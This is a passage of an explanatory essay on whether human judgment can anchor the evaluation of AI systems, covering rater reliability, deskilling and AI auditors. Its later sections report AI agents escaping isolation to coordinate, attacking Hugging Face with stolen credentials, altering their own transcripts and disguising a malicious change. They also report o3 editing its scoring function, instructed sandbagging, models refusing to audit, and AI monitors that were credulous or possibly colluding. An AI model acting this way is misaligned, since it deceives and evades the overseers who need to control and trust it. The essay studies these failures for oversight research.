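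Raters may also consult an AI without telling anyone. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33–46% had used a language model. In a follow-up study the estimate was about 30%, and it fell by roughly half when the researchers asked workers not to use one and made copying text harder. These figures are old and concern writing, where a chatbot saves far more effort than it does on a pass-or-fail mark, but chatbots are now much better and more widely used. If a bank employee pastes answers into a chatbot from the same family as the judge, the judge is being checked against a related model, and the spreadsheet of human labels will look the same as if the employee had done the marking.

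Some standards openly combine human and AI work. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audited MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations. Five copies of an AI auditor reviewed each of 1,047 test items, and at least four of the five found the label suspicious in 279 cases (26.6%). Physicians agreed that there was an error in all seven of the reviews they carried out. This is encouraging, but seven reviews are too few to rule out a true agreement rate as low as about 65%.

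Combining people with AI often doesn't help even when nobody hides anything. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating things. Adding the AI improved results where people were better on their own, but adding people made results worse where the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they involved much weaker AI than today's, and they didn't measure how skills change over years of such work.

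For the bank, this means that asking staff to approve a judge's verdicts is most likely to help on tone, which they probably assess better than the judge, and least likely to help on fees, where a judge with the right fee schedule may already be more accurate than they are. Requiring staff to approve every verdict could make the fee verdicts worse.

### Wrong about items, but still setting the standard

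A defender of premise 5 can accept nearly all of this evidence. It shows that people often measure badly, but on matters of value they also set the standard to measure against. Tallam gives the example of reviewers who split over whether a customer-service bot should offer a refund at once or suggest troubleshooting first. Neither side has misread anything. The company has to choose a policy, and she argues that leaving the choice to a majority vote among hired annotators would be an abdication. This is the argument from authority again, and low agreement among raters doesn't weaken it. Two employees can disagree about curtness because the bank has never decided what it means.

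The bank would lose information by averaging away disagreement of this sort. Chehbouni and colleagues make a similar point about contested labels such as hate speech. Judge models tend to agree with one another more than people do, so replacing people with them makes the labels look more reliable while hiding real differences of opinion.

Even mathematics needs some decisions like this. Scientific American reports on a project called First Proof, in which experts graded proofs written by AI. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to fix, as journals do when they accept a paper with minor revisions. Some proofs fell close to that line, so the best model's score was either six or seven out of ten.

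But the right to set a standard doesn't make anyone good at applying it, so this reply doesn't defend human judgment on the fee questions or the FrontierMath answers, where people were wrong.

A defender of human judgment can point out that people have corrected their own standards by using better procedures. The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified used twice as many reviewers per problem as the 2024 one, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a way to correct labels that record which meaning a word has in a sentence. A panel of models ranked 4,917 items by how strongly its predictions contradicted the existing label. Independent experts then decided the suspicious cases under a rule fixed in advance, without counting the models' vote. Of the 211 items whose labels changed, GPT-5.5's answers matched only the new label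 in 190 cases and only the old label in five. GPT-5.5 can't have memorised the new labels, because they didn't exist when it was trained.

That result is good evidence for the new labels, but it is weaker than it looks because models had chosen which items to review and highlighted candidate answers for the experts. The models therefore had some influence on which labels changed, and perhaps on the experts' choices.

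In these cases AI systems raised many of the objections, and people could act on them because they could check them. An engineer can confirm that tests are faulty by writing a correct fix and seeing it fail them, whoever first suspected them. This makes human judgment a better end point than the error rates suggest, as long as people can recognise the mistakes once somebody points them out. FrontierMath already comes close to failing that condition. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve and the hardest take days, so a reviewer with less time must rely partly on the AI's explanation of what is wrong.

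## Whether the expertise at the end of the chain is thinning

People can correct a faulty answer key only if some of them can still recognise the fault, a skill they learn largely by doing the work themselves. AI systems are taking over much of this work. If reviewers' skills fade as a result, the bank's labels could get worse even if it collects them the same way as before.

### How automation takes away practice

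The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation because the situation is unusual, but the operator no longer gets routine practice. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones make it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argues that after enough time spent only watching, an experienced operator may have become inexperienced.

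She thinks people develop useful knowledge of a plant only by acting on it and seeing whether they were right. In her day, former manual operators monitored the automated plants, which were therefore "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have."

*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* calls the later generation's problem "never-skilling". Junior doctors who get diagnoses from an AI during their formative years may never learn to diagnose patients themselves. The same could happen in any profession where people become senior by doing routine work. If an AI does that work instead, there may eventually be nobody with enough experience to judge the AI.

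The bank would have this problem if its judge model handled the clear cases and staff reviewed the 4,000 doubtful ones. New employees would then learn what counts as a misleading answer mostly from answers their experienced colleagues disagree about.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) predicts that better checking tools will reduce people's later unaided performance only if the tools slow how fast people gain skill enough relative to how fast they lose it. Suppose an employee loses a tenth of their skill each month and gains 8 points through practice. Their skill settles at 80, where the gain equals the loss. If an AI judge takes over half the practice, the gain drops to 4 points and skill eventually settles at 40. But a veteran who starts at 80 still has about 69 after three months and 61 after six, while a recruit who starts at zero never gets above 40. Real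 skills don't decay this neatly, but the example shows why a workforce can look skilled for as long as its veterans stay.

### What happened to doctors who used AI

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The centres switched the tool on or off depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies,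 and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

This was an observational study, and the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The drop in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they search for growths. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that withdrawal time could significantly affect detection. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the result a "contested first signal", partly because the number of advanced growths found per examination didn't fall, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

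When using AI, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than the doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI looks helpful in randomised trials partly because doctors have become worse at finding adenomas without it. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

The drop also seems too fast for forgetting to explain. Within three months, doctors with decades of experience became about a fifth less likely to find an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues themselves argue, when dismissing another explanation, that such doctors' skills are unlikely to change much over a short period. They suspect that relying on the tool made doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. If so, the effect might disappear once the tool was gone.

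Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in Norway in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so the detection rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

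| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on days without AI, while the tool was in use on others) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after the tool had gone) |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after the tool had gone) |

Neither Norwegian group showed a significant change between the first phase and the last. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but most of it disappears after adjusting for differences between patients. Of the thirteen doctors, six did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed the same. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary.

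The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. The tool didn't help the experienced doctors, so they had little reason to rely on it. Their results are also compatible with anything from a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one, to a rise of about two.

Some studies report that unaided performance held up or improved. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year Japanese study in which detection without AI didn't decline, though doctors might have improved over three years anyway. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees practised stitching while an AI showed them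 the path an expert's instruments would take. They still did better than a control group when they worked without the guidance. The tool showed trainees how to stitch but left the stitching to them, which may matter more for their skill than whether a tool uses AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on doctors who use AI and finds direct evidence of lost unaided skill only in the Polish study. Sánchez concludes that nobody has established how large or lasting such effects are. The review also covers a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, in which AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Patients benefited, but radiologists in such a programme get much less practice.

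### Learning with an AI at hand

Randomised experiments give clearer evidence about a different question, which is how much people learn while an AI helps them. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study done at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 Python programmers who had never used the library Trio. All had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

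Programmers who used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 on a test than those who didn't, and they weren't significantly faster. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. That matters for oversight because a person who checks an AI's code needs to find its errors.

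The way people used the chatbot seems to have mattered. The seven who asked it only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. The four who had it write all the code averaged 39%, and the four who kept asking it to find or fix problems averaged 24%. These groups were small, and the participants chose their own approach, so more capable programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz also came right after the tasks and covered a new skill, so it can't show whether people lose skills they already have.

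Larger studies have found similar results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people solved arithmetic problems or answered questions about texts. Those who had used an AI and then lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was gone, though people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask.

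Not every experiment finds that AI help harms later skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial in high-school mathematics in which an unrestricted chatbot lowered students' later scores, while a tutor designed to guide them largely avoided the problem. Another experiment found no later loss of skill. The most relevant study for the bank followed people who checked claims with AI help over several weeks. They did better while they had the help, but their accuracy on new claims just after using the AI declined over that period. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cautions that the learning experiments don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

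### Young workers

If AI is replacing the work juniors learn from, employers may be hiring fewer juniors. In the August 2026 update to their "Canaries" study, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers.

A rival explanation is remote work. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also ones people can do from home, and employers may hesitate to hire beginners whom they can't train in person. Which explanation is right matters more for AI policy than for the supply of experts, because a profession that stops hiring beginners will run short of seniors whatever the reason. Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment, which suggests that most graduates are still finding work, though that work may not be developing their judgment.

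*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the available statistics on AI adoption mostly record how people use the skills they already have and provide little evidence of whether new people are acquiring them. The paper claims that existing measurements would be slow to show AI eroding learning at scale, but not that this is happening.

### Who can grade an AI

There is much less evidence about the people who evaluate AI. No one seems to have published a count of the people who can write or grade expert-level tests, or evidence on whether that number is falling. Experience with FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified shows that the work is slow, but it doesn't show that qualified people are hard to find, because a company willing to pay more might find plenty.

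Demand for human auditors of AI systems is growing. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California has passed laws that set standards for organisations employing these auditors and create a registry of them. Nearly 30 countries support a statement calling for independent evaluations. In guidelines described in the article, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues warn that a proper audit needs experts in subjects as different as privacy, mental health and cybersecurity. The article gives no figures for how many such experts there are.

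Some qualified people may also not be free to say what they find. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the auditor laws, said auditors have told her they are careful because they want AI companies to let them back in. Counting experts who depend on the companies they audit overstates how much independent judgment is available.

### Whether a few experts are enough

Two people could do the bank's 300 daily checks, so if most of its staff lost the ability to judge an answer, a handful who kept it could still supply the labels. Written standards that a judge model can apply would let those few cover more answers.

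A small group may also keep its skills. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those on teams for elite contests. Among newer users who reached the main university contest, which doesn't allow AI, those who had shifted further towards AI-style practice tended to do better there. The study suggests that contests without AI select people who use AI to learn instead of to avoid practice. These are correlations among unusually motivated people, so they are weak evidence about bank employees who mark answers because it is their job.

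A few experts wouldn't solve the problem permanently, because labels go out of date as fees, customers and chatbots change. The bank has to keep finding people to make new ones, and they should have learned to label answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. If every recruit learns the job by reading those verdicts and correcting the ones that look wrong, then after a few years their idea of a misleading answer will come largely from the judge. Hiding the verdict when they label new answers would stop it from influencing them directly, but they would still apply the standard they had learned from the judge. The chain would then be partly circular, which premise 4 rules out.

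This argument shows that the need for experts continues, but not that it is large. The bank might need only one or two new people a year who have learned independently. But it can't easily tell in advance which recruits will become good judges, so it probably has to train more than it will need. A very small group is also less likely to catch shared mistakes. If the last two experts trained under the same manager and misread the same rule, no other expert is left to notice the error.

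Losing this expertise would matter more for some questions than for others. A program can compare a quoted fee with the schedule even if staff remember little about fees. The bank sets its own standard for tone, but staff who rarely read answers may have little idea what they want that standard to be. The risk is greatest for questions that have right answers but no mechanical check, such as whether advice about a disputed payment will mislead a customer.

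### Keeping reviewers in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that sounded laughable, having them practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce unknown faults, so operators would need to practise general strategies for working out what is wrong. She saw little point in training people only to follow procedures and then relying on their intelligence when the procedures fail.

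The bank could train recruits on its 100 random daily checks, which include the ordinary cases they would otherwise lose to the judge. A recruit could mark these before seeing the judge's verdict or a senior colleague's mark, then discuss the differences with the colleague. Having both people mark them would take about four more hours a day, but it would train someone whose standard doesn't come from the judge.

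Tools can also be designed to do less harm to learning. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that a chatbot that explains concepts does less damage than one that does the work, and the results for the tutor in the high-school trial support this. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback encouraging people to reflect on their chatbot use led them to hand over less of their thinking. Employees in a hurry can still ignore such feedback, so it is a weaker safeguard than time reserved for work without AI.

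Whatever the bank tries, it will need to test its reviewers periodically with the AI switched off. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes an experiment that would also show what causes any decline in their skill. An organisation would introduce a checking tool to its teams at different times, in random order, and regularly test everyone without it. Comparing teams that have the tool with teams still waiting for it would separate the tool's effect from changes that affect everyone over time. The organisation would also assign extra training at random to see whether it replaces the lost practice. The experiment has no results yet, but a bank with several branches could run a small version.

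Such tests need supervision. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about a quarter of participants used AI despite strict warnings not to, so the researchers switched to a platform that let them record participants' screens. The bank should also keep test answers with planted errors out of its live system. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a machine's failures to keep operators alert would make them stop trusting it.

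She also noted that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators. Reviewers of a judge model that is wrong on one answer in five see plenty of mistakes to learn from. If the error rate falls to one in a thousand, a reviewer who checks 100 answers a day will see about one mistake every two weeks, and the bank will have to provide nearly all of the practice itself.

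## What happened when investigators relied on AI analysts

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks when about 1,200 agents that it had meant to isolate from one another began communicating on an improvised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test scored them.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They were qualified to judge the evidence but didn't have time to read most of it, so they had AI analysts read it.

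### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators had six days on site. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board with over 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Even if the average was one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than thirty years to read all the transcripts.

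The investigators used free computing credits from OpenAI, worth about $400,000, to run analysts based on the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The analysts searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages. METR calls the analysts "often-unreliable". GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the analysts may have shared blind spots with the agents they were studying.

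METR thinks a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. But it says people alone couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available.

### What people checked

The investigators read many messages and passages from many transcripts. An AI analyst had usually chosen the passages, though the investigators also read some at random and some that OpenAI's researchers pointed out. The agents' shorthand made the reading slow. For example, the first message on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". For most of the investigation, they thought PHASEONE meant a stage in some joint project, and they learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

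The AI analysts' best-supported analysis concerned timing. The transcripts didn't show when each action happened, so the analysts wrote a program to estimate this from moments when an agent happened to learn the time. The investigators then asked OpenAI for the exact times of twenty actions. The ten times the program had read directly were right to within seconds, and the ten it had estimated were right to within a few minutes. A larger automatic test found a typical error of 12 seconds, though the worst was about nine hours. The evidence for this analysis came from OpenAI's own record of the times, so it didn't depend on anyone's judgment of what an agent was doing.

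The investigators also used random sampling to estimate how much evidence they were missing. During their second visit, when they had about 285 transcripts, they had analysts look for the agents that wrote 100 random messages. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analysts found the agents that wrote three of them. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found six. Even six out of fifteen meant that most of the relevant activity was missing, and OpenAI then supplied a much larger set of transcripts. When an analyst repeated the test on that set, it found the likely author of 99 of 100 messages. Even if all those matches are right, the true share could be as low as about 95%.

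The findings that drew the most attention had weaker support. The figure of 700 attackers came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which read every transcript and marked the agents that took part. The account of their motives came from AI analysts that read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts classified about 60 of these agents as mainly wanting to understand the scorer, and about 30 as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR says it had no time to inspect this analysis carefully and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

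People can check some of these results much more easily than others. To confirm that an agent joined the attack, a person only has to read the relevant passage, which the analyst can point to. The search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, and METR counts only three to six as genuine. Confirming that an agent *never* did something requires reading its whole transcript. So the analysts' reports that something happened deserve more trust than their reports that it didn't.

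### What the analysts got wrong

One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, asked to look for anything interesting, made many claims that proved unfounded when checked, though it also found some real conflicts between agents.

An early search for deception also failed to flag that agents had altered some of the transcripts. The investigators later came across examples and ran a dedicated search, which found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the alterations they found were small and easy to spot.

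Like Li and colleagues' monitor, an analyst that reads an altered transcript sees only the record. The message board helped here because it was a second record of the same events. METR accepts that a thorough enough alteration might leave no trace in a transcript. It thinks it unlikely that any agent did this, because it would then expect to find some moderately ambitious attempts too, and it found only small experiments. The board may also have been altered, because OpenAI copied it after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the board much but can't rule it out.

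The analysts also tended to take the side of the agent they were reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that wrote this up didn't make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the case and said the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous".

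A second check by an AI moved the verdict further from the truth. The episode shows that a checker can read the evidence, disagree with the first verdict and still be wrong because it accepts the wrongdoer's own standard of what counts as permission. Both analysts ran on the same model, so a model from another developer might not have made the same mistake.

METR also couldn't rule out that its analysts had lied. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack knowing that its actions were out of scope, and reading the transcripts might have made it more likely to consider cooperating with other agents. The investigators saw no sign of lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed it. For the same reason, they report only that they found weak and rare evidence of agents trying to deceive people, and that their search could have missed a few much clearer cases.

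### Relying on the company

The investigators depended on OpenAI as well as on their AI analysts. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and said it hadn't redacted them. The investigators saw no sign of redaction, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

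The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the terms and limited the investigation to the week of the attack. METR accepts no payment for such work, but acknowledges that the risk that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions and praises OpenAI for providing more data when asked.

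The investigation relied on different sources for different findings. The times rested on OpenAI's records, and the authenticity of the transcripts rested mainly on OpenAI's word. People judged the individual episodes they read closely, but the count of attackers and the analysis of their motives depended mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which nobody had validated on these transcripts.

### A test against human labels

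A developer can measure an AI auditor's errors if people have already labelled similar transcripts. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) provides 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 of them, found some suspicious behaviour in 1,676 and labelled the other 1,014 normal. METR presumes the unreviewed transcripts are normal, but estimates that about 6% of them are mislabelled.

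The dataset concentrates on reward hacking, which is getting a good score by cheating, and sandbagging, which is deliberately doing worse than one could. METR found 103 natural cases of reward hacking but no clear cases of sandbagging in existing transcripts, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag in various ways and had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the recorded reasoning. The reward hacking labels therefore rest on people's judgment of what the agent did, while the sandbagging labels come from METR's own instructions to the model.

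In the 2025 tests, the best AI auditors caught 80–90% of the bad transcripts while raising false alarms on 5% of the normal ones. Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* At the same false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that scored its work so that the work would always pass.

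Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to audit the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that the models would have complied with a different prompt, but they kept METR's prompt so that the results would be comparable.

These detection rates probably overstate the auditors' ability. METR warns that its staged examples are often obvious, that a capable agent might sandbag more subtly, and that some sandbagging may leave no sign in a transcript. METR found the natural cases of reward hacking by looking for odd scores and telltale words, with some help from automated classification. Any cheating these methods missed isn't in the dataset, so the detection rates don't count auditors' failures to catch it.

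### When most alarms are false

An auditor that catches 80% of bad runs with a 5% false-alarm rate seems good, but its usefulness depends on how common bad runs are. METR cautions that the proportions in its dataset don't show how common they are. If a company's agents complete 100,000 runs and misbehave in 100 of them, the auditor would be expected to flag 80 of the bad runs and 4,995 of the good ones.

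| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Normal runs | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

The auditor raises 5,075 alarms, of which 80 are real, or under 2%. It is still useful, because reading 5,075 runs at random would turn up only about five bad ones. But if a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 850 hours, and people who find a real problem in only one alarm out of sixty may stop reading carefully.

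A second auditor could review the alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 64 bad runs and about 250 false alarms, so about 20% of the remaining alarms would be real. It would also miss 16 bad runs, on top of the 20 that the first auditor missed. If both auditors made the same mistakes, the second review would not change the results.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a project with a similar design. Claude Opus 5 judged agents' transcripts for severe misbehaviour. For each case judged severe, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best case that the behaviour was absent, then decided whether to overturn the verdict. Because it reviewed only those cases, it could remove false alarms but couldn't catch misbehaviour that the judge had missed. People checked severe cases in a random sample of 100 runs, compared the results with a small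 set of transcripts they had labelled by hand, and rewrote the judge's instructions where they disagreed.

Hall and Thompson conclude that current auditors aren't suitable for catching nearly every bad run, but are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. Their usefulness for estimation depends on the behaviour being fairly common. In the example, the company could correct the share of alarms for the auditor's error rates and get the true figure of 0.1%. But if the real false-alarm rate were 5.1% instead of 5%, the corrected estimate would be 0.23%, more than twice the true figure. Even with a sample as large as METR's 1,014 reviewed normal transcripts, an estimated false-alarm rate of 5% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, seven times the 0.1% the company is trying to estimate. The same uncertainty would matter much less for behaviour that appears in one run in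 ten.

Anthropic included three models that it knew to be saboteurs in a test of its own pre-release audit. Its automated auditor exposed only one of them. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. This suggests that AI auditors might pick out suspicious transcripts for people to read. Three models are too few to give a detection rate, but Anthropic could check the results because it knew from the start which models were saboteurs.

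### Developers whose models rate their own work

Developers have no such answer key for their everyday work. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that an AI model reviews about 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, about half an hour after it occurs. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries a week. Neither figure shows how accurate the review is. Near-total coverage doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the auditor in the example above read every run and still missed 20 of the 100 bad ones.

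According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all claim that their leading models have contributed to their own development. If that work includes writing tests, a model's blind spots can end up in the tests meant to reveal them. Help Net Security describes this risk for ordinary software, where agents write both the code and many of the tests.

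In September 2026, Anthropic published a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and disclosed that its own models had made the ratings. The low February figure is some reassurance, because if the models tended to credit Claude with work that people had led, they should have done so then too. But the work had changed by August, and a model might find it harder to tell who led a project when people and AI had worked closely together. To test the 26% figure, people who knew the projects would have to rate a random sample of them without seeing the models' ratings.

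METR has since made a related estimate from outside Anthropic. According to the commentator thezvi's summary of its report on Anthropic, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that AI capabilities are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. This doesn't confirm the 26%, because a model could lead a quarter of the projects and speed up progress by much more or much less than a factor of two. But the estimate draws on benchmark results, which Anthropic's models don't score for themselves.

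Few people can do this kind of outside work. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers and worries that the number of people able to evaluate these systems independently isn't growing fast enough. Readers can't fully check METR's work on Anthropic because Anthropic redacted its analysis of what might slow the acceleration, along with some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.
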